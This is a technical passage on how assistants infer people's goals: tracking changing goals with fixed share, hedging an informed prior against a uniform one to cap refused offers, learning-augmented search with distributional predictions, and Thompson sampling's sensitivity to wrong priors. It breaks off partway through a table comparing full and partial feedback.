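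Herbster and Warmuth showed that, for suitable measures of loss, *k* changes of goal in *T* choices, with *N* possible goals, add regret proportional to *k* log *N* + *k* log (*T*/*k*). This is roughly the number of bits needed to state each new goal and when the person adopted it. For four changes in 1,000 choices, with 16 possible goals, that is about 48 bits.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a limit of about 151 on the regret in the same case, for any loss between 0 and 1. If the goal never changes, their analysis without sharing gives a limit of about 37. This is roughly half the figure for Hedge in the table because their analysis is sharper. They also measure partial changes, so a small shift in the comparison between two goals counts for less than a complete switch.

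To get the best limit, the designer must know roughly how often the person's goal will change. If α is too small, the assistant recovers slowly, and if it is too large, the assistant keeps giving weight to goals the evidence has already counted against. The designer can also choose the settings for stretches of a given length instead of for a number of changes. With 16 goals and settings chosen for stretches of up to 100 choices, the regret relative to the best single goal for any such stretch is at most about 20.

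### Learning to communicate in a repeated game

So far, the assistant has had to predict what the person will do. In an assistance game, it can respond after the person acts, but it may not know what the action means. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (ICML 2026) use fixed share to help a person and an assistant work out a common language as they go along.

Imagine a drinks machine with five unlabeled buttons and ten drinks. Each day, the person is in one of ten moods. They press a button, and the machine, which cannot observe the mood, chooses a drink. In the general game, each of *T* rounds has three steps:

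1. The person sees their goal for the round and chooses an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and chooses a response.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the goal, the action and the response.

The assistant gets only partial feedback, because it never learns what its other responses would have earned. The person, who also knows the goal, can work out what any other combination would have earned. The assistant needs no goal prior, as long as the goals don't depend on how the pair plays.

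The yardstick is the best joint policy in hindsight. This is a fixed rule for which button to press in each mood, together with a fixed rule for which drink to serve for each button. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret as

α × (total reward of the best joint policy) − (total reward actually earned)

where α is now the fraction of the best reward that the pair aims for.

### Why the target is 63%

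The drinks machine has nearly a trillion joint policies, far too many to treat each one as an expert. The researchers simplify the problem by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Once each button has a drink, the person can press whichever button best suits their mood. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has more on it, a property called submodularity. When this property holds, efficient methods can choose good menus, but they guarantee only 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible reward.

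This number comes from filling the menu greedily, each time adding the drink that suits the most moods not yet covered. Suppose some set of five drinks would together suit all ten moods. Then at every step, at least one of those five suits a fifth or more of the uncovered moods, so the drink we add does too. After five drinks, at most (4/5)⁵, or 33%, of the moods are still uncovered. As the number of buttons grows, this bound approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%.

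Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with regret that becomes negligible at a reasonable rate. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that when choosing a fixed number of sets to cover as many items as possible, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Any instance of this problem can be turned into an assistance game in which the items are goals, the sets are responses, and the person's actions serve only as signals. A learning algorithm that beat 63% could then solve the NP-hard problem when run on randomly drawn goals. That would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomized algorithms would exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

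The obstacle is computation rather than missing information. If a game is small enough to list every menu, an algorithm could treat each menu as an expert and aim for the full reward.

### A stable planner and an adaptable assistant

In the algorithm, the person simulates a planner that chooses both players' policies in each round, based on the goals in earlier rounds. The assistant never sees the plan. Instead, the assistant runs a separate copy of fixed share for each of the person's actions, and each copy learns from the rewards which response to that action works best.

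The regret then splits into two main parts:

assistance regret ≤ (the planner's regret) + (the assistant's tracking regret against the planner's choices)

There is also a small term for the chance that the planner changes its policies more often than expected. Each change forces the assistant to learn again, so the planner has to be stable. The researchers use a planning method that rarely switches policies, and they reuse the same random numbers when it turns its calculations into a menu, so that the menu changes only when the calculations do.

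If we ignore the number of actions and logarithmic factors, the planner has regret of about √*T* and changes policies about √*T* times. The assistant's tracking regret over *p* stretches is about √(*Tp*), which is *T*^(3/4) when *p* = √*T*. Over 10,000 rounds, for example, the planner might switch 100 times, and the tracking regret would be about √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000.

The pair can reduce the total to about √*T* if they agree on a code beforehand. When the planner switches, the person enters a secret random sequence of actions to announce a new policy, then spells out the policy in the code. The assistant can then follow it without trial and error. In a game of a million rounds with the drinks machine, this takes 26 button presses per switch, during which the person may get the wrong drinks. The secret sequence is long enough that the chance of it ever occurring by accident is at most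 one in a million. No algorithm can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, but nobody knows whether a pair can reach √*T* without agreeing on a code first.

The number of actions makes a big difference in practice. If we leave out logarithmic factors and set the unknown constant to 1, the *T*^(3/4) limit for the drinks machine stays above one point per round for about three million rounds, or about 7,000 with a shared code. Including the logarithmic factors would raise both figures, although Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

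### Goals that respond to the assistant

The guarantee fails if each new goal can depend on what the pair has done so far. Suppose there are ten goals and nine buttons, and the pair earns a point only if the assistant names the goal exactly. In hindsight, a joint policy that gave each goal except the rarest its own button would have been right at least 90% of the time.

But an opponent who knows how the pair has played can keep them from being right more than half the time. To be right about a goal more often than that, the pair needs a button that the assistant takes to mean that goal with a probability above one half. No button can do this for two goals, so nine buttons can cover at most nine of the ten goals. The opponent chooses a remaining goal, which the pair gets right at most half the time. The person and the assistant can't avoid this by changing the code at random, because each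 makes those random choices separately.

In this game, the regret against the full reward is at least 0.4 points per round, however long the game lasts. Lowering the target to 63% does not solve the problem, since 63% of 0.9 is still about 0.57. Few people choose their goals to defeat an assistant, but they often decide what to do next based on how well the last task went, and the guarantee does not cover goals chosen that way.

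### What the person has to do

To follow the algorithm, the person must remember every earlier goal, run the planner again in each round, and press the button the planner selects even when another looks better. The assistant's part is easier, since it needs to know only its own possible responses and the rewards it receives.

If the person behaves differently, the limit on assistance regret no longer applies. Fixed share still lets the assistant do nearly as well as the best slowly changing set of responses to the buttons the person presses. But if the person's choice of button has little to do with their mood, even the best responses may earn very little.

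## Using a prior while limiting the damage if it is wrong

Fixed share lets an assistant recover from a change of goal because no goal's weight can fall too low. An assistant can guard against a bad prior in much the same way, by giving every goal a minimum probability before it makes its first offer. This keeps most of the benefit of a good prior and limits the harm from a bad one.

### The hedged prior

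A hedged prior mixes the informed goal prior *q* with a uniform distribution over the |*G*| goals. If the uniform part gets a share ε, the probability of goal *g* becomes

*h*(*g*) = (1 − ε) *q*(*g*) + ε/|*G*|

Under the coarsened-posterior rule, a person with goal *g* refuses at most log 1/*h*(*g*) offers. Since *h*(*g*) is at least as large as either term in the sum, two limits hold for every goal:

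- refusals ≤ log 1/*q*(*g*) + log 1/(1 − ε)
- refusals ≤ log |*G*| + log 1/ε

With ε = 0.1, hedging puts the first limit only 0.15 bits above the limit for the informed prior, which often makes no difference because refusals come in whole numbers. The second limit doesn't depend on the informed prior. With 16 goals and ε = 0.1, nobody refuses more than 7 offers, even if the informed prior gave their goal a probability of zero. A smaller ε brings the first limit closer to the limit for the informed prior but raises the second. With ε = 0.01, the difference is 0.014 bits and the maximum is 10 refusals.

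The same mixture can supply the starting weights for Hedge, which also copes with slips. It raises the lowest weight for any of the 16 rooms from 10⁻¹⁵ to at least 1/160. With β chosen for this new minimum, the upper bound on Hedge's regret over 1,000 choices falls from 297 to about 106.

A uniform hedge is less useful when there are very many possible goals. The Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, so the cap there would be over 1,300 refusals.

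### The corridor with a hedge

In the corridor with sixteen rooms, a hedge of ε = 0.1 gives room 1 a probability of about 0.82, so the assistant still opens that door first. If the visitor walks on, room 2 has a probability of 0.087 and the rooms beyond it have a combined probability of 0.097, so the assistant switches to the corridor door. It keeps opening that door until room 15, where the last two rooms are almost equally likely. The log makes room 15 slightly more likely, so the assistant opens the door to that room.

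| Assistant | Average refusals if the log is right | Average if all rooms are equally common | Most refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the log | 0.11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Minimax | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Hedged, ε = 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 2 |

The hedged assistant starts 90% sure that the log applies to this visitor. Only one visitor in ten would walk past room 1 if the log applied, but 15 in 16 would if all rooms were equally common. If the visitor walks past room 1, the probability that the log applies therefore falls to 49%.

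The best assistant depends on how likely the log is to be wrong. Suppose the log is right with probability 1 − *w*, and all rooms are equally common with probability *w*. The hedged assistant has the lowest average of the three when *w* is between about 1.5% and 48%. It is better to trust the log completely when *w* is below that range, and to ignore the log when *w* is above it.

The designer doesn't need to know *w* precisely, because any ε between about 9% and 48% leads to the same offers in this corridor. With ε = 1%, the assistant tries the first three rooms before switching to the corridor door. This assistant averages 0.112 refusals if the log is right, compared with 0.111 for one that trusts the log completely, but its worst case is 4 refusals instead of 15.

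### An older form of the compromise

Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed a similar compromise in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. They suggested first limiting how far the worst case may exceed the minimax value, then choosing the procedure within that limit that has the best average under a prior based on experience. In the corridor, the hedged assistant solves this problem. Among assistants that don't randomize and never get more than two refusals, none has a lower average if the log is right.

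Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, explain why the two approaches are connected. For the estimation problem they study, limiting the worst case is equivalent to preparing for every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × the original guess + ε × any distribution at all

An imaginary opponent chooses the second distribution to do the most damage. The uniform distribution is a simple substitute for the opponent's choice, but not always the best one.

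The problem is to estimate many numbers after measuring each one once, with random errors that have a variance of 1. Reporting the measurements unchanged gives an expected squared error of 1 for each number, whatever its true value. If the prior gives each number an equal chance of being −2 or 2, a Bayesian estimate always lies between −2 and 2, so when the true number is 50, the squared error is about 2,300. With ε = 0.2, the hedged estimate has an expected squared error of at most about 1.67 for any true number.

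Hedging can also be unnecessary. If the numbers must lie between −1 and 1, and the prior puts half its probability at each end, the ordinary Bayesian estimate is already minimax, and the hedge doesn't change it.

Koenker and Gu note that a prior estimated from a whole group can work well on average but fail badly for some individuals. An assistant with a prior learned from other people runs the same risk, and the cap on refusals protects people with unusual goals.

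### Folders the user has not opened before

Fern and colleagues tried a mixture of this kind on records of 810 requests to open or save a file, in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders for each request. A simulated user started in the first, so a correct first suggestion took no clicks, and choosing either of the other two took one. The user accepted a suggestion if it shortened the route and otherwise navigated as efficiently as possible.

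The informed prior came from an earlier program by Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, which considered only folders the user had already opened and the folders that contained them. Fern and colleagues mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution over all the folders. The weight on the uniform distribution, ε, was the proportion of past requests that had gone to a folder the user had not opened before. If 20 of the first 100 requests were for such folders, for example, ε would be 0.2, and every folder would have a probability of at least about 1 in 1,130.

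| Average clicks per request | One set of suggestions | New suggestions as the user navigates |
|---|---|---|
| Informed prior alone | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| Mixed with a uniform distribution | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Mixing cut the number of clicks by about 4% when the assistant made one set of suggestions and by about 8% when it kept revising them. A likely reason is that a user who ignores the suggestions and starts navigating gives evidence about where they are going, but the assistant can use that evidence only if the right folder is still on its list. Windows users had needed about 2.6 clicks without any such program, so most of the reduction came from the informed prior, and mixing added a modest further gain.

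Setting ε from the record is sensible because the record shows the share of requests for which the informed prior has no basis for a prediction. However, that share shrinks as familiar requests accumulate, so the assistant will be poorly prepared when someone who has worked in the same few folders for years starts a new project.

### Consistency and robustness

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off under the name "algorithms with predictions". *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020), a survey by Michael Mitzenmacher and Sergei Vassilvitskii, defines consistency as how well an algorithm does when its prediction is perfect, and robustness as how well it does when the prediction is arbitrarily bad. Both usually compare the algorithm's result with the best possible result in hindsight. In the corridor, the average number of refusals when the log is right measures consistency, and the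 largest number of refusals for any goal measures robustness.

Robustness can require giving up more performance than it does for the hedged assistant there. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) considers someone who sees a series of offers and must accept or reject each one for good. Without predictions, they can guarantee half of the best possible expected reward. If they follow an unreliable prediction, they get all of it when the prediction is right but may get nothing when it is wrong. They can also choose at random whether to follow the prediction. If they follow it with 60% probability and ignore it otherwise, they get at least 80% of the best reward when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. These two percentages add up to 100 whatever probability they choose, and no method does better when the predictions can be anything.

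Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, study a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for *b*, and who has only a predicted distribution for the length of the season. Their method buys √*b* days after the best day according to the prediction, or earlier if the prediction gives very little chance of the season lasting that long. Compared with the best plan for someone who knows the true distribution, the extra cost grows like √*b* when the prediction is right and never faster than *b* log *b* when it is wrong. They prove that any method with the first guarantee must risk an extra cost of about *b* log *b*.

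A skier who wants more protection can choose a parameter λ between 0 and 1. This limits the cost to 1 + 1/λ times that of the best plan, however bad the prediction is. With λ = 1/2 the factor is 3, and with λ = 1 it is 2, the standard guarantee without any prediction. But the guarantee for an accurate prediction gets worse by a factor of 1 + λ.

An assistant loses less by hedging in the corridor because a wrong offer there is not final. It loses one point, learns something, and can make a different offer next. The skier, by contrast, can't return the skis, and the person choosing among offers can't go back to one they rejected. An assistant also loses more by hedging when it learns only how its own choice turned out, because favoring one option then leaves it with less evidence about the others.

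An algorithm with a good trade-off between the two extremes can still be brittle. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) uses this term for an algorithm whose performance can drop from the consistency guarantee to the robustness guarantee after an arbitrarily small error in the prediction. The hedged assistant in the corridor isn't brittle. If 5% of visitors are equally likely to choose any room and the rest follow the log, its average number of refusals rises only from 0.20 to 0.28.

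### Searching with a predicted distribution

Researchers have worked out how performance declines between these extremes for search in a sorted list. Each comparison shows whether the target is the chosen item, comes before it or comes after it. Ordinary binary search checks the middle of the remaining list, so it needs at most about log *n* comparisons for *n* items. If a prediction is available, bisection instead checks the item that splits the remaining predicted probability in half. This is closely related to the coarsened-posterior rule, since each step removes at least half of the remaining prior probability.

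Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues (2024) recount in *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* that if the prediction *p* is right, bisecting the predicted probability takes at most H(*p*) + 1 comparisons on average, where H(*p*) is the entropy of *p*, and that no method can average fewer than H(*p*)/3. But if the prediction is wrong, the number of comparisons can grow in proportion to the length of the list, *n*. For example, suppose the prediction for a list of 1,000 items gives the first item a probability of 0.9, the second 0.09, and so on. The first remaining item always holds more than half of the remaining probability, so bisection checks the items one at a time. If the target is near the end of the list, this takes almost 1,000 comparisons, while ordinary binary search would need at most 10.

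Reducing the prediction to a single best guess doesn't solve this. If the target is equally likely to be a quarter or three quarters of the way along the list, bisection finds it almost at once. A method that searches outward from one guessed position will start far from the target at least half the time, and will then need about log *n* comparisons.

The solution that Dinitz and colleagues propose alternates between the two kinds of search in rounds numbered *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

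1. Bisect the predicted probability 2ⁱ times.
2. Check whether the target is within 2^(2ⁱ) places of either end of the remaining list. This distance is 2 in the first round, then 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.
3. If it is, use ordinary binary search on that stretch, which takes about 2ⁱ comparisons. If not, discard both stretches and begin the next round.

Their guarantee measures the error in the prediction by the earth mover's distance, η. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If every predicted position is 50 places too early, η is 50. The expected number of comparisons is at most

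4H(*p*) + 8 max(log η + 2, 1) + 8

The proof starts with a search that has taken a long time. By then, the bisection steps have left so little predicted probability around the target that at least half of the target's true probability must be moved in from outside the remaining list. If the target is far from both ends of that list, this probability must move far, so η is large. If the target is close to one end, the second step soon finds it.

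No method can avoid the dependence on log η. Suppose the target is always the same one of the first 1,000 items in the list, but the prediction gives all 1,000 equal probability. The entropy is zero because the target never varies. But the prediction doesn't help find the target among those 1,000, so the search still takes a number of comparisons proportional to log 1,000. The guarantee is therefore the best possible apart from its constants.

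Those constants are large enough to matter. Even with a perfect prediction and a target that never varies, the formula's upper limit is 16 comparisons, as many as ordinary binary search needs for about 65,000 items. The experiments better show how the method performs in practice.

In the first experiment, the items were about 200,000 whole numbers, and the predicted targets lay close to zero. Dinitz and colleagues then moved the real targets away by varying amounts. Bisection was best when the prediction was exact but soon became worse than ordinary binary search as the targets moved. The alternating method worsened more slowly and was only slightly worse than ordinary binary search when the error was very large.

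They also tested bisection on an equal mixture of the prediction and a uniform distribution, which is the hedged prior with ε = 0.5. Its performance declined gradually too, but it was less robust than the alternating method.

The second experiment used records of who answered questions on three websites. On Ask Ubuntu and Super User, the alternating method used 20–25% fewer comparisons than the other methods, but on Stack Overflow it was about 10% worse than plain bisection. The hedged prior was only marginally better than bisection on these data, possibly because the hedge protects mainly against very large errors. A slightly outdated prediction is likely to be wrong by only a few places, but the uniform part of the hedged prior gives no extra probability to items near the predicted ones.

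### From lists to trees

A sorted list is a simple tree, and folders and roads form more complicated ones. *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz and Dong, 2026) studies searches in which checking a point in the tree shows which neighboring point leads towards the target. The method alternates between splitting the predicted probability and searching outward from the edges of the area that remains. Because that area can have many edges in a tree, rather than the two it has in a list, the method uses a few extra checks to reduce them to two starting points, at least one of which is as close to the target as the closest edge was.

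The average number of checks is at most proportional to H(*p*) + *k* log η, where *k* is the pathwidth, a measure of how intricately the tree branches (1 for a simple path). No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Running the method in parallel with an ordinary search also keeps the total within a constant multiple of log *n*.

In their experiments, the target was equally likely to be at any of half the points in a tree, and the researchers replaced a growing share of those points in the prediction with wrong ones. These are the average numbers of checks:

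| Tree | Trusts an exact prediction | Robust method, exact prediction | Trusts an entirely wrong prediction | Robust method, entirely wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg roads | 11.8 | 14.3 | 20.6 | 15.5 |
| US roads | 11.2 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Artificial, pathwidth 2 | 16.3 | 21.1 | 30.5 | 23.3 |
| Artificial, pathwidth 3 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 22.1 |

The robust method made the search 22–32% longer when the prediction was exact and 19–25% shorter when it was entirely wrong. With a quarter of the points wrong, trusting the prediction was still better. With half of them wrong, the robust method did better on all four trees, though only barely on the US roads.

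The comparison leaves out a search that ignores the prediction. Such a search could halve the remaining points with each check, so it would never need more than 20 checks on either artificial tree. The robust method averaged more than that even with an exact prediction. The prediction helped little in these tests because it ruled out only half the points. The results show that the method is stable when predictions are wrong, but they don't show that using this prediction was worthwhile.

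### Two measures of a wrong prior

These search results use the earth mover's distance, but relative entropy, which Fern and colleagues use in their theorem on wrong priors, also works for search. *Learning-Augmented B-Trees* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a search tree that places each item at an expected depth proportional to the logarithm of 1 over its predicted probability. If the predictions are wrong, the extra time per search is at most proportional to the relative entropy.

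Giving every item a minimum probability caps the search time in data structures that rely on predictions, much as a hedged prior caps refusals. In *Learning-Augmented Search Data Structures* (2024), the expected time to find an item grows with log(1/*f*) or log *n*, whichever is smaller, where *f* is the fraction of searches that are for that item and *n* is the number of items. Adding random noise to the predictions does not give the same protection. *Robust Learning-Augmented Dictionaries* (2024) points out that for one common type of search tree, predictions can be skewed enough to cancel any amount of added noise, which can make the tree as slow as a plain list.

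The earth mover's distance and the relative entropy can rank errors in opposite orders. If the prediction puts all its probability on item 500 and the target is always item 501, the earth mover's distance is 1, but the relative entropy is infinite. If 1% of searches are for an item a million places away from the usual one, and the prediction gives that item a probability of 0.01% instead, the relative entropy is only about 0.05 bits, but the earth mover's distance is about 9,900 places.

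Relative entropy does not account for how close goals are to each other, so it applies to any list of goals but treats a near miss like any other miss. The earth mover's distance counts a near miss as a smaller error, but it requires defining the distance between goals. A folder hierarchy provides a natural definition, while the distance between a bridge and a house is less clear.

### From search to assistance

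The guarantees for search don't transfer directly to an assistant. A searcher can check any item at any time, but an assistant in the corridor can't find out whether the visitor is going beyond room 8 until the visitor gets there, so it can't run the alternating method.

The lower bounds don't transfer either, because they count every comparison, not just refused offers. Finding one of a thousand equally likely items takes about nine comparisons on average, but in a corridor with a thousand rooms, the minimax assistant gets at most one refusal, however wrong the prior is.

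An assistant can still get credit for near misses by spreading its hedge around the predicted goals. Suppose the goals lie along a line, like rooms in a corridor. The assistant replaces each predicted goal with a cluster, in which a goal *d* places away gets a share proportional to 1/(*d* + 1)². These proportions add up to less than 2.3, so a goal *d* places from a predicted one needs at most about 2 log (*d* + 1) + 1.2 extra bits. The cheapest way to turn the predicted distribution into the true one moves probability an average distance of η. Because logarithms grow more and more slowly, the average of log (*d* + 1) can't exceed log (η + 1). The theorem on wrong priors then gives

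expected refusals ≤ H(*p*) + 2 log (η + 1) + 1.2

Suppose there are a million goals, people's goals have an entropy of 2 bits, and every prediction is 10 places off, so that the prior gives the real goals no probability. This limit is then about 10 refusals, compared with 23 for a uniform hedge with ε = 0.1. In the corridor with sixteen rooms, the uniform hedge has the lower limit when all rooms are equally common, at 7.3 compared with 11.3. It also adds less to the limit when the prior is right, 0.15 bits instead of 1.2.

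Spreading the hedge by distance is most useful when there are many goals and the prior is likely to be slightly wrong. It works less well when goals are arranged like the leaves of a branching tree, because the number of goals within a given distance can grow exponentially with that distance, leaving each goal only a tiny share of the cluster's weight.

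## When the assistant's choices decide what it learns

The limits on the number of refused offers hold because the person reveals what they want regardless of what the assistant does. When a visitor in the corridor refuses one door, the assistant sees them open the other. A wrong prior then leads to at most a logarithmic number of refusals. Other assistants learn only how people respond to their own suggestions. A music player that chooses a jazz song doesn't learn how the listener would have responded to a folk song. Because its choices depend on its prior, a wrong prior can prevent it from getting the evidence that would correct that prior.

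### Evidence that arrives anyway

Fern and colleagues point out that people often reveal their goals even when the assistant does nothing, because their first moves make sense for some goals and not for others. The assistant then has little need to choose actions to gain information. In the corridor, an assistant that never opened a door would still see which room each visitor entered.

An assistant can lose evidence about the user's goals by doing too much. Suppose a program suggests a folder for each new document, and the user accepts it or picks another, so the program always learns which folder was right. If it files every document itself, it learns of a mistake only when the user notices and moves the document.

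### A task that hides the goal until the end

The proof that planning is PSPACE-complete in the general hidden-goal model uses a task in which the person's moves give no evidence about their goal. Fern and colleagues build the task from a logic puzzle similar to the one they used for minimax planning. The goal is again a condition on a set of true-or-false variables. It is chosen at random from a list, and the pair earns a point if it holds at the end. Here, though, the person and the assistant take turns setting the variables, and the person sets each of theirs by tossing a coin, whatever their goal.

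1. If the assistant can respond to the coin tosses so that every condition always holds, it earns the point for certain without knowing the goal.
2. If it can't, then under any strategy some sequence of tosses leaves some condition false. The person may have that condition as their goal, so the expected reward is less than 1.
3. To decide whether an expected reward of 1 is possible, one must therefore solve the puzzle, and this kind of puzzle is PSPACE-complete.

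For example, the person might set *x* and the assistant *y*, with the conditions that at least one variable is true and at least one is false. The assistant can satisfy both by making *y* the opposite of *x*. But if the conditions are "*y* is true" and "*y* is false", it can satisfy only one and must choose using only its prior. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to a goal that only 10% of people have, it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, and nothing that happens before the end can correct this mistake.

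The helper-action model removes this danger, although perfect planning is still just as hard. In the corresponding proof for that model, the coin tosses come from the environment rather than from the person, and the person can refuse only the last offer, so even a careless assistant is refused at most once.

### Thompson sampling

An assistant that sees only the response to its own suggestion faces what researchers call a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. It must balance suggesting what seems best now against trying other options to learn about them. A popular method is Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper on clinical trials. Before each suggestion, the assistant does the following:

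1. It picks one possible type of person at random, using its current probabilities.
2. It makes the suggestion that would be best for that type.
3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees the response.

The assistant therefore chooses each option with a probability equal to its belief that the option is best. If it is 99% sure that someone prefers jazz, it plays jazz 99% of the time.

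Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how much this method depends on the prior in the simplest case, with two options and two types of person. They measured regret against always choosing the better option for that person. If *p* is the prior probability of the person's actual type and *T* is the number of rounds, the worst-case regret grows like

- √(*T*/*p*) when *p* is small
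- √((1 − *p*)*T*) when *p* is close to 1

They proved matching upper and lower bounds, although the upper bounds assume that a single response cannot change the probabilities too sharply. Over 10,000 rounds, the formulas give 1,000 for *p* = 0.01 and 10 for *p* = 0.99. These figures show how regret grows, not its size, because the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For *p* = 0.01, the lower bound is about 4 points, and the upper bound exceeds the 10,000 points at stake.

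The growth is much faster than in the helper-action model. Reducing the prior probability of the truth from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 adds 6.6 to the limit on refused offers but multiplies √(*T*/*p*) by ten. The formula equals *T* when *T* = 1/*p*, so it gives no useful limit until about 1/*p* rounds have passed. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, like that of room 16 in the corridor, that many rounds would never pass in practice. With full feedback, Hedge can keep the regret for a goal with that weight below 300 over 1,000 choices.

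### Why the evidence comes so slowly

Liu and Li's constructed worst case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose every listener finishes half of the jazz songs that the player chooses. Folk lovers finish 53.5% of folk songs, and other listeners finish 46.5%. This listener is a folk lover, but the player starts out 99% sure that they aren't.

The player learns nothing about the listener's type from jazz songs. At first, about one song in a hundred is folk, and each response to a folk song gives the player about 0.014 bits of evidence on average. It needs 6.6 bits before the two types look equally likely, which takes about 460 folk songs. At the initial rate, it would play only 100 folk songs in 10,000 rounds.

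The player chooses folk more often as the evidence builds up, but a rough calculation suggests that the listener still finishes about 300 fewer songs than if the player always played folk. The largest possible loss is about 354 songs, if the player chose only jazz. If the player could also learn after every song whether the listener would have finished a folk song, it would get the same evidence in about 460 rounds, and the listener would finish only about 16 fewer songs.

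A less confident prior would help when the prior is wrong, but it would do more harm when the prior is right than it does in the helper-action model. If the player is 90% sure instead of 99%, √(*T*/*p*) falls from 1,000 to 316 when the prior is wrong, but √((1 − *p*)*T*) rises from 10 to 32 when it is right. The two figures always multiply to *T*, so reducing one raises the other by the same factor. In the helper-action model, by contrast, a 10% hedge adds only 0.15 bits to the limit on refused offers when the prior is right.

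A small prior probability isn't always a problem. Liu and Li note that Thompson sampling can do well with a uniform prior over a very long list of types, each with a tiny probability. This is probably because many similar types prefer the same option, so the assistant still tries it often.

### Short interactions

With a new user, an assistant may have only a few chances to make a suggestion. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one. They measured the error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The reward lost on average is at most

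2 × *H*² × total variation distance × reward range

where *H* is the number of rounds and the reward range is the largest possible difference in average reward between two options.

The *H*² comes from two effects. At each step, the wrong prior changes the assistant's choice with probability at most twice the total variation distance, so the chance of at least one different choice over *H* steps is at most 2*H* times that distance. A different choice early on can affect everything the assistant learns later, so it may affect the reward in up to *H* rounds.

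Suppose a news site shows each visitor ten articles, and its prior leaves out a type that makes up 1% of visitors. The relative entropy is then infinite, but the total variation distance is 0.01, so the site loses at most 2 clicks per visitor on average. If the missing type makes up 5% of visitors, the bound rises to 10 clicks, which is the most the site could lose anyway. With 100 articles per visitor, the bound becomes useless once the distance reaches 0.005.

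Simchowitz and colleagues show, with an example they admit is contrived, that no general bound can grow more slowly than *H*². In the example, a site has a very long list of articles, only one of which interests the visitor. It also has a special article that a small share ε of visitors like best of all. The others find it dull, but their exact response to it reveals which article they want.

With the right prior, Thompson sampling shows the special article with probability ε at each step because it might be the best one, and so sometimes finds out by accident what the visitor wants. If the prior gives the special article no chance of being best, the assistant never shows it and has to keep guessing. It then loses about ε*H*²/2 clicks, or 5 clicks over 100 rounds when ε is 0.1%.

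The direction of the error also matters. In a simpler example from the same paper, one option is worth half a point and a second is worth nothing, but the prior gives the second a small chance of being worth a full point. The assistant tries the second option at most once before seeing that it is worth nothing, so the person loses at most half a point. If the second option is instead worth a full point to some people but the prior rules this out, the assistant never tries it, and those people lose half a point in every round.

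### Options that never get a chance

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) explains why more time may not correct a badly wrong prior. The prior's influence usually fades when data arrive regardless of what the assistant does. But under Thompson sampling, an option that the assistant believes has less than a 1/*T* chance of being the best gets less than one trial on average in *T* rounds. If the prior has wrongly ruled that option out, the assistant collects no data that could correct the error.

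Their limit on the average regret per round therefore has one part that shrinks with time and one that doesn't:

√(*K* ln *K* / 2*T*) + √(*K D* / 2)

Here *K* is the number of options, and *D* is the relative entropy, in natural logarithms, between the true distribution of an option's quality and the one the assistant assumes. With two options, 10,000 rounds and *D* = 0.01, the first part is about 0.008 and the second is 0.1, so over all the rounds the wrong prior adds 1,000 points to the limit. The same relative entropy between goal distributions would add only 0.014 to the limit on refused offers in a task. The second part is an upper limit, but Cai and colleagues give an example in which the regret per round stays constant.

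This is compatible with older results showing that Thompson sampling eventually overcomes any prior that doesn't rule out the truth. In those results, the person and the prior stay fixed as the number of rounds grows. In the pessimistic ones, the problem gets harder as the number of rounds grows, for example because the truth has an ever smaller prior probability. A particular assistant needs enough rounds to overcome the prior it actually has.

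Ruling options out is also the main benefit of a good prior. Suppose a site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 rounds, and an accurate prior leaves only ten articles with a realistic chance of being the best. That prior lowers the limit that Cai and colleagues prove on regret per round from 0.59 to 0.16. A designer who wants the site to give every article a fair trial must give up much of this advantage.

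To decide what to try, an assistant needs more than accurate predictions of the next response. Suppose one listener finishes half of all folk songs at random, and another is equally likely to finish all of them or none. The best prediction for the first folk song is 50% for both, but only with the second listener does playing it show whether they will finish the rest. Cai and colleagues therefore have a prediction model generate a series of possible future responses to each option, and the assistant chooses the option that does best in the generated series.

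### The price of playing favorites

Two studies suggest that a wrong prior does harm mainly because of a lack of feedback, rather than because of a weakness particular to Thompson sampling. Both examine how much regret a method must risk on other options if it guarantees especially low regret on a favored one. The best available combinations of guarantees form a Pareto frontier, on which improving one guarantee always worsens another.

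Koolen calculated this frontier for two experts with full feedback in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*. The learner predicts a series of yes-or-no outcomes, and each outcome shows how well both experts did. Lattimore (2015) studied partial feedback in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* and showed that if a method guarantees regret of at most *B* on one of *K* options over *n* rounds, its worst-case regret on some other option must be at least on the order of *nK*/*B*.

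The table compares the two for 10,000 rounds and two options. The figures for partial feedback leave out constants, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

| Guarantee on the favored option | Regret on the other, full feedback | Regret on the other, partial feedback |
|---|---|---|
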